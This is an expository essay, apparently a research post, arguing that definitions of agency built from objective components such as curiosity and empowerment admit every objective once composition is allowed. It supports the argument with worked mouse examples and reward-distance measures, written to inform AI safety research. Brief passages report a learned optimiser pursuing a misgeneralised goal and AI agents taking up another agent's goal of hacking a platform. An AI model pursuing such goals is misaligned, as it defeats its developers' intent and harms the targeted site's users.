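# Why definitions of agency based on objective components become trivial under composition

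## What a definition of agency has to do

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is roughly a thing that perceives its surroundings, acts on them and pursues goals. People and animals are the standard examples, and a chess program is a common artificial one. A stone is not an agent. This description is easy to agree on but hard to make exact. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, took the three capacities from earlier literature, defined action and perception mathematically, and left the pursuit of goals undefined.

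Some researchers define an agent by its components. Under such a definition, a system counts as an agent if its objective or architecture contains a particular part, such as a curiosity drive or a procedure that searches through plans. The definition must also limit how a designer may combine that part with other things, or it will exclude few systems, if any.

Definitions of agency have long had trouble excluding things. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) collected about ten of them, including one from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that this definition can be read too broadly. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, and if receiving input counts as sensing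 and producing output counts as acting, then every program, including one that prints the payroll, is an agent.

A definition like that is trivial, meaning that every system in the domain satisfies it. A definition can be very broad without being trivial. Franklin and Graesser's own definition required a system to act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, in ways that affect what it will sense later. They accepted that thermostats qualified and conceded that the resulting class was probably too large to be useful as it stood. But the payroll program did not qualify, because its output does not normally affect its later input and it runs once and then stops.

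The word is no more settled thirty years later. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI's covers systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, and Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent object that researchers apply the same word to programs that call tools, programs that pursue an objective over many steps and programs that adapt over time. These need different tests, so grouping them under one word makes results hard to compare or reproduce.

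### A mouse, some cheese and the basic terms

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse at the centre of a small grid. A block of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and gets the cheese if it moves to the correct side. The example doesn't specify how the mouse decides. Suppose the mouse is simulated and contains a planner, which is code that predicts where each move leads, scores the results and picks the better move.

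Scoring requires an objective function, which assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes. The mouse's objective function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. An objective function is called a reward or utility when the aim is to maximise it, and a loss when the aim is to minimise it.

A policy is a rule that specifies which action a system takes, or the probability of each action, given what it observes. The planning mouse's policy is to go to the side where the cheese is. The mouse has two possible observations and two possible moves, so only four policies involve no chance: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left, and always go right. Their average scores are +1, −1, 0 and 0. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and away from it otherwise, averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A policy specifies what the mouse does but not how it arrives at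 the choice, so two mice with different machinery can have the same policy.

Composition means building a new function or system from an old one by wrapping it, adding to it or placing it inside something larger. Multiplying the mouse's score by −1 gives an objective that rewards missing the cheese. Installing the planner in a toy car makes it one part of a larger system. A class is closed under composition when composing a member in the permitted ways always gives another member. The choice of permitted ways matters a great deal. If we start from 2 and may only add or subtract even numbers, every result is even, because the even numbers are closed under that step. If we may add or subtract any whole number, we can reach every whole number from 2, so we learn nothing about a number from knowing that it was built from 2.

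A working note called *Metric of agency* describes the same difficulty for objectives. It counts a function as agentic if one of three drives is a component of it, and it lets an outer function F operate on that drive. It then notes that the result can be anything unless F is restricted.

Triviality can also come from a constant objective. If the mouse's objective gives 0 to every outcome, all four policies are optimal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes the general point that if the utility may be constant, every variable in a causal model counts as a rational agent. Calling such a variable an agent leads to no false predictions but also no informative ones. The paper reserves the term "non-trivial agent" for an agent whose behaviour differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it.

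### Why researchers want a criterion

A modern AI system learns its decision procedure in training. An algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network until the network scores well on an objective that the developers chose, and the resulting procedure may be one they never intended. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguished what a system is optimised for from what the system itself optimises. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for an object that would, but does no searching itself. Image classifiers are generally like the cap, but training could also produce a network that runs its own optimisation, for instance by comparing plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective, as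 opposed to the base objective used in training.

The two objectives can differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the system may navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. Developers who want to know of this danger beforehand need a test that separates networks that have become optimisers from those that have not.

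Researchers also want to tell agents from tools. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces severe risks from advanced AI to systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. It proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. People could use it as a research tool, or as a guardrail that checks the actions an agent proposes. The plan includes measures to prevent agency from emerging by accident, and researchers would need some way of recognising agency to tell whether those measures had worked.

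The line between agent and tool is often unclear in practice. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) observes that a person may be almost perfectly agentic in one context and as easy to manipulate as a tool in another. Asking what the operator intended does not always help. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site. That goal came from another AI agent, not from any human.

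A trivial definition is useless for either purpose. A developer learns nothing from a test that every network passes.

### Four places to look

An observer can judge whether a system is an agent by looking at the objective someone specified for it, its internal machinery, its behaviour, or its response to changes in its environment. Each approach requires different evidence.

The written objective is the easiest to inspect, since it is a formula or a few lines of code. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, offers a definition based on the objective as a way to detect mesa-optimizers. The objective adds together curiosity (a drive to seek out situations that the system's own model predicts badly), empowerment (the largest amount of information the system's actions can carry about its later observations), and a term for mesa-optimizers.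 Once the qualifying formulas are stated exactly, we can check whether a system meets the definition by reading its objective, and we can use a proof to determine what else meets it. Neither the reading nor the proof shows what the system will pursue after training. Levine notes that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially in conditions that differ from training.

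Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal architecture, specifically the algorithm it runs, and not by its inputs and outputs. A programmer can check the mouse by opening the file and finding the planner. But a trained network is a mass of numbers, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model find its way through grid mazes and applied probes, small auxiliary models that read information off a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map of the maze and plans several moves long. To show that the network meets a definition based on architecture, an experimenter also needs evidence that the choice of move depends on the plan, and can get it by altering the plan inside the network and seeing whether the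 move changes.

Behaviour can be observed without access to a system's internals. MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better than chance one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal. The observed choices must be varied enough to distinguish between rival hypotheses, which can take more variety than one would expect. One of Arghal and colleagues' mazes contained a key but no door. The model reached its goal in 98.9% of runs, yet it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a distractor, but a weak goal of collecting keys could have produced the same figures. They also warn that a system may fail because it lacks skill rather than a goal, and that a system with a harmful goal may behave well when doing so serves that goal.

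Levine makes the general point that behaviour is also ambiguous because the same actions fit many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. A mouse that walks left may want the cheese and believe it is on the left, or it may just as well be avoiding the cheese and believe it is on the right.

Kenton and colleagues look instead at what a system would do if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the flow would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. To test a system, an experimenter changes how its actions lead to results, gives it a chance to learn of the change, and watches whether its policy changes too. Levine describes the test for a thermostat that somebody has rewired from a heater to an air conditioner.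 When the temperature drops, the thermostat calls for more output, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat does not adapt, but its designers would probably have built a different one had they known about the wiring, so the experimenter must also decide whether the system includes the designers.

A definition can draw on several of these places at once. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat generates actions in the simplest way, but on this account it has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt.

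Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that behaviour or internal states can give an objective measure of goal-directedness. In their view, such tests measure how well a system fits the formal model that somebody has chosen for it. One problem is deciding how finely to describe a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right, some systems fit a given model better than others, and a definition that every system satisfies fails because it doesn't distinguish between them.

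### Three altered versions of the mouse

Small changes to the planning mouse produce cases that pull the four kinds of evidence apart.

In one version, the planner runs as before, but the program discards the plan and the mouse always goes left. In another, a crossed wire sends the mouse right when the planner chooses left, and left when it chooses right. In the third, a programmer replaces the planner and its objective with a fixed table of the choices the original mouse made in the two situations.

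| Version | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right | Average score | Planner present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | goes left | goes right | +1 | yes |
| Plan discarded | goes left | goes left | 0 | yes |
| Direction reversed | goes right | goes left | −1 | yes |
| Choices copied into a table | goes left | goes right | +1 | no |

The mouse that discards its plans and the mouse with the crossed wire both still have the planner and its objective, but the first finds the cheese only by luck and the second never finds it. The mouse with the table has neither a planner nor an objective, yet it makes the same move as the original every time. Nobody could tell these two apart from a record of their moves in this grid, however long. An outside observer would have to change the grid to find a difference, for example by making a step to the left move the mouse to the right.

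## Defining agents by the drives in their objective, and why everything then qualifies

One way to define an agent by its components is to list the drives that its objective must contain. Kapelko does this with a single formula. On this account, agency arises in a system that minimises the loss

A = αC + βE + γM

where C, E and M are the terms for curiosity, empowerment and mesa-optimizers, and the weights α, β and γ set how much each one counts. Kapelko treats A as the ideal and rates other systems by how close their objectives come to it.

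The formula is meant to reconcile two older ideas of agency. One is that nobody can compress an agent's behaviour into a short rule, and the other is that an agent is an optimiser that accepts short-term difficulties for the sake of a long-term goal. These seem to conflict, because a perfect optimiser always does the best thing, which makes it predictable. Kapelko replies that knowing what the agent optimises would not be enough to predict it, because an observer would also need its whole past experience. Curiosity keeps pushing the agent into new experiences, and empowerment makes it turn them into something it can control.

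Kapelko also checked the two drives against six instrumental goals, meaning goals that help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring resources or continuing to exist. All six could be described as curiosity, empowerment or both. The check is loose, because Kapelko's table lists three of the goals, including self-improvement, as "curiosity or empowerment" without settling which. Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on weak formal grounds.

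### The two drives

Kapelko's formula for curiosity is

C = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here x ranges over the things that might happen next, p(x) is the true probability of x, and q(x) is the probability that the system's model gave it. If one thing definitely happens, p is 1 for that thing and 0 for everything else, and the sum reduces to −log q for the thing that happened. Base-2 logarithms give the value in bits. If a mouse's model gave probability 1/2 to what the mouse then saw, the mouse's curiosity value is 1 bit. If the probability was 1/4, the value is 2 bits, and if it was 1, the value is 0.

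Kapelko equates this sum with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The sum is actually the cross-entropy, and *Joar questions*, Kapelko's earlier note answering a mentor's questions about the definition, uses the usual symbol for cross-entropy. The two quantities are equal when one outcome is certain, but not in general. For a fair coin whose odds the model has exactly right, the divergence is 0 but the cross-entropy is 1 bit, so a system that seeks high cross-entropy would keep tossing the coin indefinitely.

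Curiosity is included because it helps a system learn when rewards are rare. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained programs to play video games with prediction error as a reward. In one game, a maze of nine rooms, the game's only reward was a point for finding a vest. Even the best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps, so a program moving at random had little chance of finding it. Rewarding prediction error led the program to explore before it had earned that point. A program trained on curiosity alone got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster.

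A program rewarded for plain prediction error might also watch leaves moving in a breeze forever, because nobody can predict them pixel by pixel. Pathak and colleagues avoided this by training a network to guess which action had led from one screen to the next. Tracking leaves doesn't help with that guess, so the training didn't push the network to represent them. They then rewarded the programs for errors in predicting the network's description of the scene. Kapelko's formula includes no such filter.

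Empowerment is the work of Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*. They wanted a utility function that would suit any animal or robot, so that designers would not have to write a new one for every task. Sugar matters to a bacterium, status to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and in each case, they observed, having more of it means having more options. Counting the available actions is a poor measure of options, though, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues instead measured how much the actions can determine what the system senses later:

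E = max I(a; s)

In this formula, a is a sequence of actions, s is the sensor reading after the last action, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions the system could use to choose its actions.

Kapelko uses the same formula and splits the mutual information into H(s) − H(s | a), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(s) is large when the actions can lead to many different results, and H(s | a) is small when each action has a predictable result. A mouse that can go left or right, and can see where it ends up, has 1 bit of empowerment. With four distinguishable destinations it would have 2 bits. It has none if it is glued to the floor, or if a coin toss decides where it ends up whatever it does.

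Suppose the mouse may be in any of three rooms. In room 1 it is stuck in a tube, and nothing it does changes what it senses. Room 2 is a fork in a passage it knows well. Room 3 is a fork it has hardly explored.

| Room | Probability the model gave to what the mouse saw | Curiosity C | Empowerment E | C + E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the tube | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, the familiar fork | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
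| 3, the unfamiliar fork | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

An objective function on these rooms is a list of three numbers, so we can write C = (1, 0, 2), E = (0, 1, 1) and C + E = (1, 1, 3).

### Which way the drives point

Curiosity and empowerment are both supposed to attract the system. *Agency*, an earlier draft of Kapelko's text, sums up curiosity as "I go where I don't know" and empowerment as "I go where I can do more". But Kapelko's system minimises A, so with positive weights it would avoid both surprise and control. A mouse that minimised C + E would have no preference between rooms 1 and 2 and would stay out of room 3, which scores highest on curiosity and ties for highest on empowerment.

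Kapelko's paper does not fix the signs of the weights, so negative weights could repair this, but it is unclear which weights should be negative. In the abstract, Kapelko describes curiosity as minimising prediction error and empowerment as maximising control, but in the main text the agent looks for situations that its model predicts badly. The mouse would go to different rooms under these two descriptions.

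| Reading | What the mouse minimises | Values in rooms 1, 2, 3 | Preferred room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights positive | C + E | (1, 1, 3) | 1 or 2 |
| The abstract | C − E | (1, −1, 1) | 2 |
| The main text | −C − E | (−1, −1, −3) | 3 |

Pathak and colleagues reward their policy for reaching situations that the predictive model gets wrong, while training the model to get them right. Training minimises one combined quantity, in which the policy's reward has a minus sign and the model's error has a plus sign. Kapelko's formula has only one curiosity term, with one weight, so it can't reward and penalise prediction error at the same time.

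This looks like an error that Kapelko could correct by writing separate objectives for the policy and the model. The correction wouldn't make the definition more selective if the drives may still be combined with anything else, because the proofs of triviality hold for both positive and negative weights.

### Wrapping the drives in another function

*Metric of agency*, the unsigned working note that counts any function with one of these drives as agentic, has the same formula. The note raises a concern about functions of the form f = F(A), where F turns the value of A into another number. It concludes that with no limit on F, f "can be absolutely anything". Kapelko's published paper shares much of the note's material but omits this passage.

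The note's conclusion is a little too strong. F takes only the value of A as input, so if A gives two states the same value, f must also give them the same value.

Wrapping A in a function F can produce any objective f that gives two states equal values whenever A does. To construct F, take each value of A, pick any state where A has that value, and let F return f's value at that state. The choice of state doesn't matter, because f has the same value at all states where A has that value. Then F(A) = f. Wrapping can produce only these objectives, so it can produce every function only if A gives every state a different value.

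An objective that rewards the mouse only for being in room 2 has the values (0, 1, 0). Wrapping C + E = (1, 1, 3) in a function F cannot produce it, because F would have to turn the value 1 into 0 for room 1 and into 1 for room 2. Counting empowerment twice gives C + 2E = (1, 2, 4), which has no ties, so F only has to turn 1 into 0, 2 into 1 and 4 into 0. The quadratic F(v) = (v − 1)(4 − v)/2 does this.

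Changing the weights easily breaks ties like the one in C + E. For a weighted sum αC + βE, rooms 1 and 2 tie only if α = β, rooms 1 and 3 only if α = −β, and rooms 2 and 3 only if α = 0. Any other weights give the three rooms different values, so wrapping can produce any objective over them. Curiosity alone, (1, 0, 2), also gives them different values. Since the note's rule requires only one of the terms, wrapping curiosity is enough to make (0, 1, 0) count as agentic.

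Two states tie under every choice of weights only if they agree on both drives. Suppose there is a fourth room that the mouse knows as well as room 2 and that has the same kind of fork, but also contains cheese. Curiosity is 0 and empowerment is 1 in both rooms. No choice of weights or wrapping can turn these two drives into an objective that rewards being in the room with the cheese but not being in room 2. So the definition does exclude something, but it excludes wanting cheese, which is a plain example of a goal.

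### Adding something to the drives

Designers are more likely to add terms to an objective than to wrap it in a peculiar function. Pathak and colleagues did so when they trained a policy to maximise the sum of its curiosity reward and any reward from the game. Suppose, then, that an objective contains the drives if we can write it as A plus something else. For any objective f,

f = A + (f − A)

Any objective f can be written as A + (f − A). The first term is A, with all its drives, and the remainder f − A is another function on the same states, so every objective contains A. This holds even if A gives different states the same value, because the remainder can depend on the state directly and not only on the value of A.

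The constant objective (5, 5, 5) gives the mouse no reason to prefer any room. It equals (1, 1, 3) + (4, 4, 2), so by the rule about sums it contains both curiosity and empowerment, but the remainder (4, 4, 2) cancels every preference those drives would have produced.

One of the proof's two conditions is that the values are finite, because otherwise the subtraction may be undefined. Curiosity would be infinite if an event occurred to which the model had assigned zero probability. Kapelko prevents this by adding a small constant to the probability before taking the logarithm, so the condition holds.

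The other condition is that the remainder may depend on everything the drives depend on. Curiosity changes as the model learns. Suppose the mouse explores room 3 until nothing there surprises it. C becomes (1, 0, 0) and C + E becomes (1, 1, 1). If the remainder is still (4, 4, 2), the total is (5, 5, 3), so the objective is no longer constant. A remainder that can depend on the model's predictions would change to (4, 4, 4) and keep the total at 5 in every room. This proof would not apply to a definition that let the remainder depend only on which room the mouse is in.

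The argument works for any choice of drives, not only curiosity and empowerment. If we replaced A with a preference for room 1, or with the number of paperclips in the building, the same line of algebra would show that every objective contains that instead. Putting better drives on the list therefore doesn't fix the definition.

### The mesa term

In both of those arguments, somebody builds a new function out of A. With the third term of the formula, even that is unnecessary. Kapelko gives formulas for curiosity and empowerment but none for M. If M may be any function, and γ is not zero, then for any objective f we can choose

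M = (f − αC − βE)/γ

and A is then equal to f. With all three weights set to 1, the objective (0, 1, 0) requires M = (−1, 0, −3).

Kapelko says that where a system's behaviour has no effect on the main parts of the loss, we can regard the system as pursuing the goals of a mesa-optimizer. Anything that curiosity and empowerment fail to account for can therefore go into M. Even if M is supposed to stand for real mesa-optimizers, this description comes close to letting it stand for whatever makes the sum come out right.

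*Joar questions* contains a narrower idea, in which M breaks down into further curiosity, empowerment and mesa terms, and so on. This still admits every objective if the inner curiosity belongs to an inner model that may make any predictions, good or bad, because inner curiosity can then have any value from 0 upwards in each room. Suppose the inner model gives what happens in rooms 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1. Its curiosity is (2, 3, 0), and adding this to C + E gives (3, 4, 3). That is the objective (0, 1, 0) with 3 added in every room, which leaves the comparison between rooms unchanged. The same method works for any objective, as long as we first add a large enough constant to keep the inner curiosity from going below 0.

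Without M, the formula does exclude some objectives. The weighted sum of the two drives is (α, β, 2α + β), so the value in room 3 must equal the value in room 2 plus twice the value in room 1. Neither (5, 5, 5) nor (0, 1, 0) meets that condition. Kapelko in effect uses a restricted version of the formula to estimate what fraction of all objectives are agentic, since that calculation treats M as a fixed function, like C and E. But the formula is an incomplete definition until someone specifies M.

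### Containing a drive is a matter of how one writes the function

A function is a rule that assigns a value to each input, and an expression is one way of writing that rule. Every function has many expressions. For example, the objective (5, 5, 5) can be written as "5" or as "C + E + (4, 4, 2)". Only the second expression mentions curiosity, but both describe the same function, so a system that maximises it has the same preferences whichever expression the programmer uses. "Contains a curiosity term" therefore describes an expression rather than the function, just as "contains a 3" describes the expression "3 + 4" rather than the number 7.

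A term's presence in an expression doesn't determine whether the system seeks or avoids what the term measures. We can also write the constant objective (5, 5, 5) as −(C + E) + (6, 6, 8), so by the same rule it contains aversions to surprise and control as well as the two drives themselves. *Joar questions* notes that changing the weights alters the balance between the terms without altering their nature. That is true while the weights keep their signs, but a weight that goes from positive to negative turns a drive into its opposite. The same note allows agency to be negative, for instance when a system wastes resources or forms false beliefs. A test that only checks whether the term is present would put such a system in the same class as a curious one.

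Adding a curiosity term to an objective can change a program's behavior, but the effect depends on the other terms. In the experiments by Pathak and colleagues, programs with the term explored and found distant rewards. The game's own reward was zero almost all the time, so the total reward was nearly equal to the curiosity bonus alone. If the game's reward had been the exact negative of that bonus, the total would have been zero at every step, and the policy would have had nothing to learn from, even though the code would still have contained the term.

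If somebody wrote a program's objective by hand, a defender of the definition could reasonably go by the terms they wrote, and answer that nobody would write C + E + (4, 4, 2). But Kapelko wants to detect mesa-optimizers, whose objectives arise in training, so there is no original expression to consult. A researcher who worked out what such a network was maximising would still have to choose how to divide it into terms, and could always choose a division that included curiosity.

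A proposed criterion of meaning in philosophy had a problem of the same form. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the philosopher A. J. Ayer held that a factual statement is meaningful only if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* explains why this failed. Let S be any statement, even "the Absolute is lazy", and let O be any observation. S and the premise "if S, then O" together imply O, and the premise alone doesn't, so S counts as meaningful. The lecture notes *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) credit Isaiah Berlin with this objection and trace the fault to the lack of any restriction on the premises. In the second edition, Ayer allowed only premises that were true by definition or that passed a test of verifiability themselves. Alonzo Church's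 review of that edition, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949), showed that this was not enough. Church took three observations, none of which implies another, and formed the premise "either O1 is false and O2 is true, or O3 is true and S is false". This premise passes the test because together with O1 it implies O3. Together with S, it implies O2, so S counts as meaningful unless the premise implies O2 by itself. In that case the denial of S passes the test, which again makes S meaningful. Church built the premise from the statement being tested, just as the remainder f − A is built from the objective being tested. Ayer continued to believe that meaning and evidence are closely connected, but came to think that a watertight criterion would have to wait for a satisfactory account of how evidence confirms a statement.

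## Attempts to save the definition by restricting or measuring the objective

The proofs that every objective contains curiosity and empowerment depend on being free to apply any function to the drives or add anything to them. An obvious repair is to allow only changes that preserve the system's preferences.

### Allowing only harmless changes

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, we know exactly which changes these are. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. Their setting has finitely many states and actions, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much.

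One of the changes multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Another redistributes reward over next states, which means moving it between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. If a lever opens room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, a reward of 2 for room 1 and 0 for room 2 is equivalent to a reward of 1 for either. Rewards for steps that never happen can change in any way.

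The remaining change, potential shaping, comes from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. A designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward R for going from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a mouse in a hall can eat a crumb worth 1, or enter a corridor and then eat cheese worth 4. Either meal ends the run. With a discount factor of γ = 1/2, the route to the cheese is worth 0 + 4/2 = 2, so the mouse should take it. Suppose also that the hall has potential 2, the corridor has potential 6 and the end of the run has potential 0.

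| Step | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the crumb | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
| Enter the corridor | 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Eat the cheese | 4 | 0 − 6 = −6 | −2 |

The crumb route is now worth −1 and the cheese route 1 − 2/2 = 0. Both have lost 2, the potential of the hall, so the cheese route is still better by 1. The mouse gains 3 by entering the corridor but loses it again on leaving, when a loss of 6 counts at half weight. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the general form of this cancellation, in which only the potential of the starting state remains over a long run. They also report the converse from the 1999 paper, that any added term that isn't potential shaping will, for some reward and some environment, make a completely different set of policies optimal.

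Someone reading the shaped rewards one by one would think that this mouse liked corridors and disliked cheese, so a harmless change can make a reward look very different. Applying an increasing function to a reward looks harmless because it keeps the order of the rooms, but it can change the mouse's attitude to risk. Under curiosity alone, rooms 1, 2 and 3 of the earlier example are worth 1, 0 and 2, so room 1 for certain is as good as a coin toss between rooms 2 and 3. If we square these values, the coin toss is worth 2 on average and room 1 is still worth 1, so the mouse now prefers the coin toss.

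Suppose that a system is an agent only if its objective differs from the ideal A by no more than the three harmless changes. This definition isn't trivial, since it excludes the constant objective and the objective of being in room 2, but it also excludes most of the systems it was meant to include. The game-playing programs of Pathak and colleagues maximised curiosity plus the game's own reward, so they don't qualify if the game's reward changes the order of any two policies. Changing the weights can also disqualify a system. A mouse that maximises C + E has no preference between rooms 1 and 2, while one that maximises C + 2E prefers room 2, so at most one of them can match the ideal.

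*Metric of agency*, the working note that raised the problem of the wrapper F, argues that any restriction on F would only move the problem of defining agency from A to F. This objection doesn't apply to the rule about the order of policies, which doesn't mention agency and would be the same if A counted paperclips. It does apply to a looser rule that let a curious mouse want cheese as well. Somebody would have to decide how much a mouse can want cheese and still count as curious, and I can't see how they would do so without already having a view about what an agent is.

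In *Joar questions*, a mentor asked whether Kapelko's definition respects the three harmless changes. Kapelko answered that it does, because the changes alter the reward numbers but not the probabilities that determine curiosity and empowerment. He is right about the probabilities, but the mentor asked about the objective. A shaped version of C + E is usually not a weighted sum of C and E, so without the unspecified mesa term the formula excludes the shaped version, even though both objectives rank all policies in the same order.

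### Measuring the distance from an ideal

Kapelko then makes a system's degree of agency depend on how far its reward is from the ideal. Subtracting one reward from the other would measure this distance poorly. A reward and its double may be far apart even though they produce the same preferences, and a tiny reward is close to its negative even though they produce opposite preferences.

Kapelko instead uses a family of measures from *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). The first step is to canonicalise each reward, by replacing all rewards that differ only by shaping or redistribution with a single representative. One way is to pick any fixed policy, such as moving at random, and calculate the value V(s) of following it from each state. The new reward for a step is then the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states. In the hall, this gives −0.5 for eating the crumb,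 0.5 for entering the corridor and 0 for eating the cheese, whether we start from the original rewards or the shaped ones. The second step is to divide each canonicalised reward by its overall size, which removes differences of scale. The third is to measure the distance between the two rescaled rewards.

For a single choice between the three rooms, the recipe amounts to subtracting the average value, dividing by the length of the resulting vector, and measuring the straight-line distance, which ranges from 0 to 2. In the table, the ideal is C + E, which the mouse maximises.

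| Objective | Values in rooms 1, 2, 3 | Distance from C + E |
|---|---|---|
| Twice C + E | (2, 2, 6) | 0 |
| Curiosity alone | (1, 0, 2) | 0.52 |
| Rooms 2 and 3 both very good | (0, 9, 10) | 0.92 |
| Empowerment alone | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Constant | (5, 5, 5) | 1 |
| Room 2 only | (0, 1, 0) | 1.73 |
| The negative of C + E | (−1, −1, −3) | 2 |

Measuring how close an objective is to the ideal improves on checking for a term, because rewriting the constant objective as C + E + (4, 4, 2) no longer changes the result. But a mouse that seeks only empowerment, one of the two drives in the definition, is no closer to the ideal than a mouse that doesn't care where it is.

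The table also shows a mistake in Kapelko's argument, which infers that two rewards are close if the same behaviour is optimal for both. The objective (0, 9, 10) sends the mouse to room 3, just as the ideal does, yet it is almost as far from the ideal as indifference is. The difference would show if somebody closed room 3. Gleave and colleagues warn similarly about a system that learns which option is best but ranks the others wrongly. It behaves well until the best option is unavailable, and then picks the worst one.

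The distance measures regret, the reward lost by following the wrong objective. Suppose reward 2 ranks policy 2 at least as high as policy 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that moving from policy 1 to policy 2 then loses at most a constant times the distance between the rewards, where the loss is measured in reward 1 as a share of the gap between its best and worst policies. They also proved that the worst-case loss is at least another positive constant times the distance. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. Any other measure with both bounds agrees with theirs up to constant factors, but two such measures can still disagree about which of two systems is closer to the ideal.

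Earlier measures had weaker guarantees. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, cancels shaping by averaging rewards over independently drawn states and actions, then uses the correlation between the results. It requires no knowledge of how the environment works, and its upper bound on regret holds even in untried environments. But the averages include impossible steps, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward learned from data may have any value for such steps. Their measure, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment. Skalse and colleagues showed that both EPIC and DARD can give a positive distance between rewards that rank every policy alike. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, they found a correlation with regret of 0.778 for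 EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC.

Estimates in larger environments are rougher. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance was 0. They estimated 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the original. These estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but a cut-off for agency at 0.5 would have excluded the shaped copy even though it is equivalent to the original.

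Kapelko's ideal reward causes further problems. In *Joar questions*, Kapelko calls agency completely independent of the environment, but STARC depends on which steps the environment makes possible. Switching to EPIC wouldn't remove this dependence, because empowerment also depends on the environment. A mouse at a fork has a different ideal reward from the same mouse glued to the floor. Curiosity also changes as the mouse learns, but all three measures compare fixed functions, so applying them would require including the mouse's entire predictive model in the state.

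Above all, somebody has to choose the ideal. Kapelko says that other researchers may redefine A, and STARC doesn't rule out a bad choice. If the ideal were sitting in room 2, the curious mouse would be 1.93 away from it, close to the maximum. Kapelko's own formula doesn't settle the choice either. Minimising C + E, as the formula has it, puts the mouse at a distance of 2 from the ideal in the table, while minimising C − E, as the abstract has it, puts the mouse at 1.73.

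Kapelko hopes to find mesa-optimizers by how close they are to the ideal. The example from Hubinger and colleagues, a system that crosses mazes to reach red objects, would probably be far from that ideal, because its objective doesn't reward surprise or control. Yet developers want to catch this kind of system.

### Counting the objectives near a formula

Another way to stop the definition from admitting everything is to fix all three components in advance. Curiosity, empowerment and the mesa term are then each a fixed list of numbers, one per state, and only the weights can vary. Kapelko does this to estimate what fraction of all objectives are agentic.

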